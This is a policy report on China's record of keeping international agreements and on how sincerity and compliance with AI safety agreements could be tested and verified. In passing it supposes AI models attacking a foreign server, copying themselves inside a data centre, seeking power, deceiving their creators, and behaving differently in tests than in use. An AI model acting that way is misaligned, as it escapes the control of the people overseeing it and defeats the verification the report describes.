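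Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, narrowed the search with readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Both stations recorded growing spikes in CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them. The team used weather data to trace the air back to its source and found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That was 40 to 60 percent of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, and nobody has located the source of the rest. Members of the team wrote in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* that most of eastern China's increase came from Shandong, Hebei and the provinces around them.

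In 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among Chinese foam makers. Local governments in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei had also under-reported air pollution to Beijing a few years earlier.

China's government inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019 and announced stricter enforcement. The inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production, far less than the air measurements implied, but by 2019 annual emissions from eastern China had dropped by about 10,000 tonnes, to around 5,000, their level before 2013. Global emissions fell by 26 percent in a single year, which prevented a long delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

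Two related gases, one of them an ingredient of CFC-11, declined a year or two before CFC-11 itself. Production therefore probably began to shrink in 2017 or 2018, possibly before Montzka and colleagues published in May 2018. Beijing's environmental inspection teams were already touring the provinces by then, so domestic inspections may have started the correction that foreign exposure later completed.

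No public evidence suggests that Beijing wanted the factories to cheat. The ban was little burden on the central government, since it had accepted money for the closures and substitutes were available. Compliance failed among small foam makers, for whom CFC-11 was cheaper than the substitutes. This fits the Chayes view of weak administration better than deceit by the national government. The breach still did lasting damage, because foam made in those years may hold up to 112,000 extra tonnes of the gas in eastern China alone and will leak it for decades.

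### The hacking pledge of 2015

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies an advantage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015). They also set up a hotline and twice-yearly ministerial talks. The pledge did not cover spying for national security, which both countries intended to continue.

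China agreed under pressure. That summer, news reports suggested that Washington was about to impose sanctions on Chinese state companies and senior officials, which would have overshadowed Xi's first state visit. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate.

FireEye, an American security company, counted more than 70 active intrusions by Chinese groups in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its promise.

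But most of the decline came before the pledge. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), which covers 262 break-ins by 72 groups, dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye thought the decline had several causes. Xi was bringing the army's scattered hacking units under central control and stopping officers from using state resources for private ends. In 2013 FireEye's researchers had publicly traced years of corporate theft to a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and in May 2014 the United States indicted five PLA officers.

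The count may also exaggerate the decline. FireEye could detect break-ins only where it had customers or sensors, and it would have missed hackers who got better at hiding. The company saw no coordinated change of method across the groups, and 13 of them were still breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. One had access to an American technology company's network in the months up to March 2016 and gathered files on navigation software. Navigation software guides both delivery vans and missiles, so outsiders could not tell whether the theft broke the agreement.

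By late 2018 the American government had decided that China was in breach of the agreement. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said so that November, although he also described a "dramatic" drop in attacks since the agreement, according to Reuters. In December the Department of Justice charged two men with working for a hacking group called APT10 in association with the Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the alleged activity violated China's commitment (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). Britain accused China of breaking a similar promise to London, according to SecurityWeek.

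Prosecutors alleged that the group's campaigns ran from 2006 to 2018, with no break in 2015. If they are right, one part of the Chinese state continued its campaigns after that year.

Segal and Laskai, in *A New Old Threat*, offer two explanations for the return of Chinese hacking. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have used the pledge to win diplomatic credit while it moved the work from easily detected army units to more skilful hackers at the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have meant to stop, then decided it no longer had to keep the pledge once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and blocked Chinese investment. They note that Chinese attacks on other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia, increased in 2015 as those on American networks declined. Under either explanation, that makes it unlikely that the decline reflected a change of principle.

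The pledge probably restrained some hackers for a time, since Joyce had no reason to flatter China. But it worked best where the United States could identify the culprits and threaten to punish them, and the hotline and ministerial talks did not sustain it.

### Nuclear exports, missiles and the test ban

China's government and its critics describe the country's arms control record very differently. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 restated a "commitment to safeguarding world peace and security". The Australia-China Relations Institute (2025) found the paper's positions mostly unsurprising. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led US-China AI policy in the Biden White House, calls China's record of keeping such commitments poor and concludes that it would be unlikely to abide by limits on AI. However, the essay gives no examples of broken arms control promises.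 There is much better evidence about whether China kept some promises than others.

China's record is best on nuclear exports. In the early 1980s, Chinese organisations sold nuclear equipment abroad without international safeguards, the inspections that check whether a buyer is making weapons. China also directly helped Pakistan's bomb programme. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and in 1997 it promised the United States that it would end nuclear cooperation with Iran, which the treaty did not require. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002), a doctoral thesis that became the book *Reluctant Restraint*, reports that by the early 2000s China made few nuclear exports, most of which also had civilian uses, and that they went to sites under safeguards.

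These changes were real, but China did not have to make the largest possible sacrifice, because the treaty recognises it as a nuclear-armed state and does not limit its arsenal. The burden fell instead on its nuclear industry, which was poor and wanted customers. China later built more reactors in Pakistan, although it had joined a group of nuclear suppliers whose rules forbade new sales there. China argued that an older contract covered the reactors.

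China's record on missile exports was much worse. The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal arrangement among supplier countries to restrict sales of missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. China never became a member, but under American sanctions in the early 1990s it promised to follow the regime's basic rules. It then interpreted those rules narrowly and switched from selling whole missiles to selling parts and know-how, which still substantially helped Pakistan and Iran. By 2002 the United States had imposed sanctions on China six times over exports related to weapons of mass destruction.

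Medeiros found that few Chinese policymakers believed in the missile rules. They did not see missiles as a special danger comparable to nuclear weapons, and they asked why China should stop selling missiles while the United States sold arms to Taiwan. Aerospace companies needed the income, and the sales helped Beijing keep friends in South Asia and the Middle East.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty falls between the two. China signed it in 1996 after 45 tests, compared with 1,050 by the United States. Lawfare argues that signing locked China's nuclear programme at a low technical level, particularly in the reliability of its weapons and the design of new warheads. On that evidence, the treaty was a deep commitment for China. However, China had rushed through a last series of tests beforehand, so it gave up less by signing.

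Neither China nor the United States has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, so it is not in force. China has announced no nuclear test since July 1996, and a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors would almost certainly have detected a large one. American officials have accused China of secretly conducting very small tests, which are much harder to detect. China denies the accusation.

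### Did China learn, or only adapt?

In a 1996 article, "Learning Versus Adaptation", the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston examined why China was joining one arms control agreement after another. He asked whether its leaders had come to see security as something countries could share (learning) or had simply found that joining improved their image (adaptation). He concluded that most of the change was adaptation. China was most willing to join agreements that limited other countries' forces more than its own.

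The test ban does not fit that conclusion well, because it did limit China. In his 2008 book *Social States*, Johnston attributed China's signature partly to officials' fear of being isolated if they blocked a treaty most of the world wanted. Such concern for reputation can produce restraint that material interests alone would not, though it falls short of learning because a government can care about its reputation without changing its mind about nuclear weapons.

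In the 1990s, the same American officials pressed the same Chinese government over both nuclear and missile exports, which gave Medeiros something close to an experiment. China largely accepted the nuclear rule, wrote it into its regulations and sometimes went beyond it, but treated compliance with the missile rule as a favour to Washington that it could withdraw. Of the factors inside China that Medeiros weighed, acceptance of the rule mattered more for lasting change than the bureaucracy's ability to carry it out or competing foreign policy aims. A government that wants to comply can train inspectors and write regulations, but a skilled bureaucracy will look for loopholes if the government doesn't want to comply.

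The comparison isn't perfect, because the missile trade was also worth more to China at the time. Still, Medeiros found that American pressure usually worked by speeding up changes that had already begun. When the United States forced a change that China had been resisting, as with missiles, the change was less durable. Pressure could also backfire, and American plans for missile defence led China to go back on some of its missile pledges.

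Adaptation did turn into learning in one area, nuclear nonproliferation, over most of two decades. Talks with foreign specialists and participation in arms control forums helped create a community of Chinese experts, who explained to their government why stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was in China's interest.

Kent's *Beyond Compliance* examines a wider range of bodies, including the Conference on Disarmament, the World Bank, the International Labour Organization and the UN Committee Against Torture, and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Kent argues that long participation gradually leads a government to adopt some of the habits and expectations of the organisations it joins. According to Chan's (2008) review of the book, Kent considers the early pessimism about China's participation unwarranted.

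The claim holds up well against predictions from the 1970s that China would enter these organisations to disrupt them. It is less convincing as evidence of restraint. China ratified the Convention against Torture in 1988 but opted out of the procedure that lets the convention's committee investigate reports of systematic torture, so it could take part for decades without facing such an investigation. Kent and Medeiros also completed their studies before Xi took power in 2012, so neither could examine the disputes in which China has since been most defiant.

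### Losing cases at the WTO

China joined the WTO in December 2001 on demanding terms. It cut its average tariff from about 15 percent to under 10 percent by the end of the decade and revised or repealed thousands of laws and regulations. Reformers in the leadership wanted much of this anyway and used the WTO deadline to overcome opponents at home. In von Stein's terms, the agreement screened, because it attracted a government that was already reforming, and also constrained, because it made the reforms harder to undo.

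Members enforce WTO rules by suing one another. Companies notice a trade barrier because they lose money, their governments bring a case, and a panel decides it. Other members have brought about fifty cases against China. When China loses, it usually changes the measure. For example, the United States, the European Union and Japan filed a complaint in 2012 about China's limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. China lost the appeal in August 2014 and abolished the export quotas the following January.

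A country that loses a WTO dispute must change its conduct but owes nothing for harm already done, so it can keep the profits from several years of delay. In 2012 a panel ruled that China had illegally kept foreign companies out of its market for processing card payments. China eventually complied, but no American network could process domestic payments there until 2020. By then China's own UnionPay and mobile payment apps had taken over the market, so complying no longer cost Chinese companies much.

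The broader complaint is that China evades the rules in ways that are hard to challenge before a WTO panel. The US Trade Representative tells Congress every year that Chinese state banks and investment funds favour domestic industries, that officials press foreign companies to hand over technology, and that China reports its subsidies late or incompletely. Much of the pressure on foreign companies is verbal, and few of them are willing to prove it by testifying against the officials who license their business.

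China's good record of complying with trade rulings covers only part of its conduct, because rulings exist mainly where the offending measure was written down and someone was willing to complain. The record shows that China seldom defies a formal trade judgment, but it reveals little about conduct that never reaches a panel. In 2025 China again restricted rare earth exports, this time through licences it justified on national security grounds, an area where WTO judges have traditionally been reluctant to intervene.

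### A judgment that China refused

In 1996 China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which gives coastal states rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore and provides for compulsory arbitration of many disputes. In 2013 the Philippines brought a case against China's claims in the South China Sea. China refused to take part, arguing that the dispute was really about sovereignty over islands, a question the convention doesn't cover, and about sea borders, which China had formally excluded from arbitration in 2006.

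The tribunal rejected most of that argument in July 2016. It ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the sea, and that it had violated Philippine rights by building on Mischief Reef and by stopping Filipinos from fishing at Scarborough Shoal. China called the ruling null and void, and satellite photographs show that it has kept its base on the reef.

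China did change its behaviour in one respect. After the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, set the award aside and visited Beijing in October 2016, Chinese ships let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal. This brought China closer to what the tribunal required, but China did it to reward a friendly president rather than to obey the law. When relations worsened under his successor, Chinese coastguard ships again blocked Filipino boats and used water cannon against them.

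Weak administration doesn't explain this case, because the coastguard answers to the central leadership and did what Beijing wanted. When China ratified the convention, it presumably didn't expect a tribunal to decide a question so close to sovereignty. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would say that the agreement turned out to be deeper than China had expected, and that no other country was prepared to impose a penalty large enough to make it comply.

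### What went with compliance

The arms control case contains three different promises, so the five cases give seven results to compare.

| Promise | Could outsiders see a breach? | Cost to Beijing | Leaders' attention | Reputation at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No CFC-11 production | Yes, from foreign air stations | Low | Low at first, then higher | High after exposure | Factories cheated, then emissions fell |
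| No commercial hacking | Partly | Moderate | High in 2015 | High before Xi's visit | Fewer known attacks, then a return |
| Nuclear export limits | Partly | Moderate, falling over time | High | High after the 1989 Tiananmen killings | Large and mostly lasting change |
| Missile export limits | Partly | High | High, but tied to Taiwan | Lower, since China doubted the rule | Narrow and patchy |
| No nuclear tests | Yes, except very small ones | High, reduced by last-minute tests | High | High | No announced tests, no ratification |
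| WTO rulings | Yes, for written measures | Usually moderate | Varied | High | Usually obeyed, often late |
| South China Sea award | Yes, completely | Very high | High | High | Rejected |

Seven results are too few to establish a general rule about Chinese behaviour, and the ratings of cost are rough judgments. Even so, outside detection alone clearly doesn't ensure compliance. Everyone could see what China was doing in the South China Sea, but that didn't make it comply with the ruling. Detection helped when the leadership had no strong reason to defend what outsiders had exposed, as with the foam factories.

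When China's top leaders paid attention to an agreement, they sometimes enforced it, as when they cleaned up CFC-11 emissions, and sometimes defied it, as when they kept coastguard ships at Scarborough Shoal. Low attention is dangerous mainly when local companies profit from a breach. Reputation mattered most when China was trying to recover from isolation after 1989 or to protect a summit, and much less once the leadership had defined an issue as one of sovereignty.

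A rule that made Chinese laboratories abandon their best training runs would resemble the missile limits more than the ozone treaty. It would restrict a strategic industry, foreigners would struggle to detect violations, and many officials would suspect that the Americans had designed it to stay ahead. A rule requiring laboratories to report accidents would be much less of a burden and might gain the kind of acceptance that nuclear export controls eventually gained. But like the ozone treaty's ban on CFCs, it would depend on companies that have their own reasons to hide violations.

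### How other great powers behave

The United States has refused judgments too. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that it had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the proceedings, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Russia boycotted an arbitration over its 2013 seizure of the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise*, rejected the award, and in 2019 paid the Netherlands 2.7 million euros to settle.

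China's formal record on trade compares well with that of the United States. The United States lost a WTO case over its cotton subsidies and for several years paid about $147 million annually to a Brazilian cotton fund instead of ending them. It has also blocked the appointment of WTO appeal judges, so the appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. China joined a substitute appeals arrangement that the United States has stayed out of. Joining constrains China less than it might seem, because complaints about its hidden subsidies and verbal pressure rarely reach an appeal.

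Russia missed its 1996 deadline for ending CFC production and stopped only in 2000, with foreign funding. It told the other parties in advance that it would be late, whereas they had to discover the Chinese factories through air measurements. The US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

China is therefore not unusual in rejecting a ruling that affects its security, or in complying late when delay is profitable. Its missile exports and its hacking after 2015 are harder to excuse. In both cases China had made a specific promise to another government, and parts of the Chinese state or its state-owned industry kept doing much of what China had promised to stop.

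## Which actions would show that a commitment is sincere?

Actions are better evidence of sincerity than statements when a committed government would probably take them and an uncommitted one probably would not. Xi Jinping made the 2015 hacking pledge in public, on a state visit to Washington, and it is still unclear whether he meant it. A government that only wanted the visit to go well would have made the same pledge. Chinese leaders' statements about AI raise the same problem. Apart from the founding of CnAISDA, every entry in MIRI's collection of encouraging signals from China is something that somebody said or signed.

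### How much a speech should change anyone's mind

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates about China. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a government is committed to preventing loss of control of AI. A committed government would have a 95 percent chance of giving a speech about human control. An uncommitted one would have an 85 percent chance, because the speech requires no sacrifice and foreigners like it.

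Out of 1,000 such governments, 300 would be committed, and 285 of those would give the speech. Of the 700 uncommitted governments, 595 would also give it. About 32 percent of the 880 governments that give the speech are therefore committed, so hearing it raises the observer's estimate that a government is committed by only about two percentage points, from 30 percent.

Now suppose the government also lets foreign inspectors into its data centres. A committed government would accept such intrusive checks with probability 0.6, since even a sincere one worries about spies, and an uncommitted one with probability 0.1. Of the 880 governments that gave the speech, 171 committed and about 60 uncommitted ones would let the inspectors in, so the observer's belief that the government is committed rises to about 74 percent.

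The general rule, known as Bayes' rule, is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the action if committed ÷ probability of the action if uncommitted).

That ratio is about 1.1 for the speech and 6 for the inspections. If the government refused the inspectors, the observer's belief that it is committed would drop only from 32 to about 18 percent, because two in five committed governments would also refuse. Repeating the speech adds almost no evidence, since a government that has given it once will give it again whether or not it is committed.

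A statement can be informative when making it is risky. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* shows that this is true even of a private threat, because the government making it knowingly risks being seen as an enemy by the other side. A promise to be careful with AI carries no such risk abroad, but it may carry some at home if ministries and companies learn from it that they will have to give something up.

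Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 was slightly more informative than most. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls it his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but she is not convinced that China's leaders share foreign safety researchers' worry about models with the wrong goals. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group argues that as Chinese models approach the frontier, Beijing also has more tactical reason to show foreign audiences that it understands their concerns, particularly in markets where it wants people to adopt its AI.

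### Tying hands and sinking costs

The theory of costly signals explains which actions are hard to fake. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two kinds of signal. Leaders can tie their hands by making a commitment that people at home will punish them for breaking, or sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, though he acknowledged that the model does not explain every real case.

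*Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) models mobilising troops as an action that costs money but also makes victory more likely if war comes, and finds that this combination can lead some leaders to bluff. Similarly, a national centre for testing AI costs money but also teaches its engineers how to build better models, so a government with no interest in safety might pay for it anyway.

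Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, extended Fearon's two signaling mechanisms to four by distinguishing when the sender bears the loss and whether that loss depends on what the sender does later. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) applied the four mechanisms to AI.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | AI example from CSET | How much it would reveal about China |
|---|---|---|---|
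| Tying hands | Later, and only for breaking its word | A public commitment to test models | Little, unless somebody can punish a broken promise |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever happens | Registration requirements for algorithms | Little, because China introduced registration mainly to control content |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever happens | Tools that keep account of AI chips in data centres | More, because outsiders might notice if China stopped |
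| Reducible costs | Now, but good behaviour later offsets the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | Some, though such models are also useful commercially |

Quek tested the four kinds of costly signal in experiments. Sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made a signal more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. If this carries over to diplomacy, most small gestures on AI safety won't make a commitment more believable unless the sender can recover the cost by keeping its word.

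CSET defines a costly signal by what the sender would lose by backing down. To show sincerity, the action must also be harder on a government that does not mean it than on one that does. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why spending money in advance often fails this test. It considers how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to destroy them. An aggressive government would gain more from being trusted than a restrained one would, because it could exploit that trust later, so it would willingly spend as much. By the same logic, a Chinese government that planned to cheat would fund an excellent safety institute if it expected advanced American chips in return.

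### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

A government that means its threat loses nothing by promising publicly to carry it out, because it will not back down. Reassuring a rival is harder, according to *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026). Hawkish citizens punish a leader who gives in to a rival, but seldom one who breaks a promise to that rival. Few Americans would vote against a president for quitting an AI agreement with China, and Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections.

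Rising powers also have difficulty showing that they are sincere, because they have good reason to behave well until they are stronger. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s. It cooperated with American-led institutions, but Americans could not tell whether it accepted them or was waiting until it was stronger. Similarly, if a Chinese laboratory pauses while it is short of chips, outsiders cannot tell whether it is committed to the pause or waiting until it has more chips.

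Even a sincere government may also be unwilling to send a convincing signal. Yoder argues that signing an arms control agreement shows good intentions only if the agreement favours the other side, since a hostile government would also sign one that favoured itself. Accepting a limit on AI training that froze the American lead would therefore be a very strong signal from Beijing. But a Chinese government that feared losing control of AI might still refuse, because it would also fear depending on American goodwill.

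Yoder discusses one remedy in which the stronger country keeps some restrictions whatever the other side does, which reduces the reward for pretending. In AI policy, that could mean keeping some export controls in place during talks. A concession China made without getting chips in return would be better evidence of sincerity than one made in exchange for chips, although Beijing would also have less reason to make it.

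### Tests from cheap to costly

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a path from voluntary transparency to commitments and verified limits. Tests of sincerity can follow a similar order. The table lists actions from those that require little sacrifice from a government to those that require the most. Its time estimates are rough judgments.

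| Observable action | Part of buy-in | What a merely tactical government would do | Time needed | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders tell their own officials exactly what the commitment requires | Acceptance by leaders | Repeat a slogan | Months | The real instruction may be secret |
| Technical staff with authority attend talks | Acceptance by leaders | Send diplomats with a script, or engineers to gather information | One or two meetings | A sincere government may keep its experts at home for fear of leaks |
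| The government names a responsible agency | A body with authority | Choose one that cannot overrule anybody | Up to a year | The choice may be real but unpublished |
| The agency receives money, staff and legal powers | A body with authority | Rename existing teams and budgets | Two or three years | The money may pay for censorship |
| The government reports an embarrassing incident | Changed behaviour | Report something trivial or already public | Until an incident occurs | Silence may mean that nothing went wrong |
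| A regulator punishes a favoured company for a safety breach | Changed behaviour | Punish a small company, or one already out of favour | Several years | The company may have lost its political protection first |
| A developer delays or abandons a valuable model on safety grounds | Endurance | Delay a model that was not ready | Until a rival is ahead | Weak results or a lack of chips may be the real reason |
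| All of this continues through a serious quarrel | Endurance | Suspend cooperation to show displeasure | Many years | A calm period tests nothing |

Tests that are easy to pass are most useful when a government fails them. Naming an agency proves little, but a government that has not named one after two years is unlikely to be preparing to halt a training run. Attending talks proves even less. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials valued the talks for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably see the same benefit in listening to Americans.

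An incident report should describe something foreigners could not have discovered if it is to be convincing. If a model from a Chinese laboratory attacked a server in Singapore, Beijing might report it only because Singapore was about to. A report that a model had copied itself inside a closed Chinese data centre would be much stronger evidence of sincerity, because Beijing could have kept the incident secret.

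Punishment is harder to interpret. Beijing cracked down on Ant Group after its founder criticised regulators, so a fine on a famous AI company might have more to do with its founder's politics than with safety. Outsiders could check whether the regulator names the safety rule the company broke and applies the same rule to the next offender. Penalties against several companies with different political connections would be stronger evidence, because those companies are unlikely to have all offended the leadership at the same time.

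The last test, whether cooperation continues during disputes over other issues, takes the longest to apply, and China's record gives reason for concern. China suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 after then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. If an AI incident channel also closed during disputes over Taiwan, it would be unavailable when the two governments were most likely to misread an accident.

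The table's tests can be applied to several actions by Chinese institutions. China's diplomat-led delegation to Geneva in 2024 did poorly on the second test. CAICT's unflattering results for unnamed Chinese coding models are closer to an embarrassing report, but they described laboratory tests, not an accident. Moonshot weakened a valuable model for a stated safety reason, which comes close to meeting the seventh test, but a company's decision is weak evidence of what the government would do.

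### What secrecy hides

The Chinese government may already have stopped a dangerous training run without telling anyone. The ministries involved would probably treat the reason as a state secret, and the company would not want its investors to know. Chinese secrecy hides sincere acts as well as insincere ones, so a lack of visible sacrifice is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems.

Hearing of no halt is weaker evidence against commitment when outsiders learn of few of the halts that happen. Using the earlier illustrative numbers, suppose a committed government would halt a dangerous run with probability 0.6 and an uncommitted one with probability 0.1, but outsiders hear about only one halt in five. If they hear of one, the probability they assign to the government being committed still rises from 32 to 74 percent. If they hear of none, it falls only to about 30 percent. In a country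 where outsiders heard about every halt, hearing of none would lower it to 18 percent.

A government that wants other countries to trust it can reveal some of what it does. CSET argues that governments choose not only whether to reveal something but also how and through which channel. China could brief American officials privately on a halted training run, or let a foreign institute repeat the test that led to the halt. Either would reveal something about what its models can do, so even a sincere government might decline. But if a government never reveals anything, other countries can reasonably doubt it.

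### One action, several motives

Even a visible action that requires sacrifice may have nothing to do with foreign concerns. Yoder gives the example of China's claims in the South China Sea, which could be motivated by natural resources, military power, control of shipping or national pride. American observers need to know which, because some of these motives threaten the United States far more than others. AI measures are just as ambiguous. A ban on exporting hacking tools could be meant to protect foreign hospitals or to keep the best tools for Chinese spies.

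A restriction that serves China's own interests, such as a rule protecting Chinese children or networks, may well last, but it does not show that Beijing would give something up to keep a promise to other countries. The most revealing actions are therefore those that bring China little direct benefit. Suppose a Chinese laboratory found that one of its open models could help someone attack a brand of industrial controller used only in Europe. Restricting the model would lose the laboratory customers and goodwill, and the benefit would go to Europeans. If the government ordered the restriction anyway, it would show that it was willing to make such a sacrifice.

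### Would Washington pass?

The American government does badly on the less demanding tests. When the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met, in July 2026, the United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The voluntary scheme in the executive order of June 2026 gives the government at most 30 days of access before a release, and the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, and gives only a consulting role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's main AI testing centre.

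American evidence on the more demanding tests comes mostly from companies. An American might well see Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, with safeguards added before wider access, as delaying a valuable model. But in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University, calls the decision a claim to the moral high ground and says that access followed geopolitical camps more than safety records. Dong also argues that it was unclear to outsiders whether anyone other than the developer had assessed the model.

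Dong has a point about transparency, though Anthropic also had an obvious safety reason for limiting access to a model so good at hacking. Americans have much the same difficulty with Moonshot's decision. People in each country can attribute a foreign company's restraint to commercial or political advantage.

Dong sees the problem on both sides and writes that, to Washington, an open safety pledge without outside checks offers little reassurance, "however sincere it may be". Dong would rather rely on tests that outsiders can repeat than wait for political trust.

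Changes of leadership make American signals less durable. Patell and Guest point out that standard signalling models treat a government's intentions as fixed, but officials and their aims change. A sacrifice by one American president is little evidence of the next president's intentions. Xi has led China since 2012, so his actions are better evidence of Chinese policy for as long as he rules, but they do not show what his successor will want.

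### What scientists can learn from each other

Scientists from rival countries can often speak more freely than officials. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading researchers from China and the West. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting near Oxford in 2023, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. At a later meeting in Beijing, participants agreed on the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* says the red lines cover systems that can copy or improve themselves on their own, seek power or deceive their creators.

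These meetings can reveal whether Chinese specialists mean the same thing by "loss of control", which tests they trust and what they think their government would reject. They may also show whether such ideas reach officials. Concordia AI reported in 2025 that Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI, had discussed safety privately with Chinese officials in Shanghai. It also reported that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, had warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself.

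But no scientist can commit the Chinese government to anything, and the people who attend meetings on AI safety are more worried about AI than most officials. Some also have local interests. In Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Andrew Yao calls for safety governance and promotes Shanghai as a world centre for it. Beijing gives up little by letting professors sign a statement, so an uncommitted government would probably allow it too.

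Contact between experts has helped countries carry out agreements. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of permissive action links, devices that prevent people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Earlier contact between specialists helped the United States share the technology with the Soviet Union, while a lack of such contact hindered sharing it with China and Pakistan.

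RAND also warns that AI safety methods can make models more capable, which gives a government with tactical motives a good reason to attend safety talks. It therefore considers risk management and incident reporting safer subjects than technical research. AI Frontiers notes that Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, on a trade blacklist in March 2025. The listing discourages conversation without forbidding it, so a drop in meetings would not necessarily mean that the Chinese side had lost interest.

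The best evidence of sincerity from these dialogues would be a government turning one of their proposals into law. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed requiring developers to demonstrate to their own authorities that a model will not cross the red lines. Neither China nor the United States requires this. If China added this to its registration rules, and the CAC then refused a leading company's model for failing to meet it, the professors' agreement would have led to a decision that cost the company money.

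## Could other countries check compliance inside China?

Scientists in South Korea and Japan helped trace emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, to China by measuring the air, without entering a Chinese factory. Training an AI model releases no such gas, so outsiders checking compliance with an AI agreement would depend much more on the access China gave them. How much access they would need depends on the rule they were checking.

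| Rule | What outsiders would have to establish | Best evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set amount of compute | Companies describe their work truthfully, and nobody trains a larger model elsewhere | Chips, buildings and electricity use | Chips that nobody declared |
| Safety tests before release | The developer tested the model it released and reported the real results | The model itself, if outsiders can get it | Models that behave differently in tests |
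| Incident reports within 24 hours | Nobody kept an incident quiet | Company logs and staff | Incidents that only a few people know about |

The testing rule is the easiest to verify for models with open weights, which include many of China's best. Before release, the developer would give an international office its test results and a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that would change if anyone altered the files. After release, anyone could download the model, compare the fingerprint and repeat the tests without visiting China. This would show whether the developer had reported its tests honestly, though the tests might still miss a danger.

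Closed models are harder to test because their developers won't hand over the weights. Some AI chips offer "confidential computing", which lets two parties run agreed code on data that neither can copy. In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think this could allow joint tests of closed models, but doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a capable government.

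Checking a training limit requires far more access, but a frontier training run leaves far more physical evidence, since it occupies thousands of chips for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates three tasks that need different methods: checking the work a company declares, making sure its known data centres do nothing else, and looking for hidden data centres.

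Incident reporting is the least burdensome of the three rules but the hardest to verify, because an incident might involve only one server and a few engineers.

### Looking for data centres from outside

Other countries can look for data centres in China by satellite without China's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Cooling equipment makes these sites recognisable, because a row of cooling towers is unusual for a fairly small building. Smaller sites are harder to identify, since a site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

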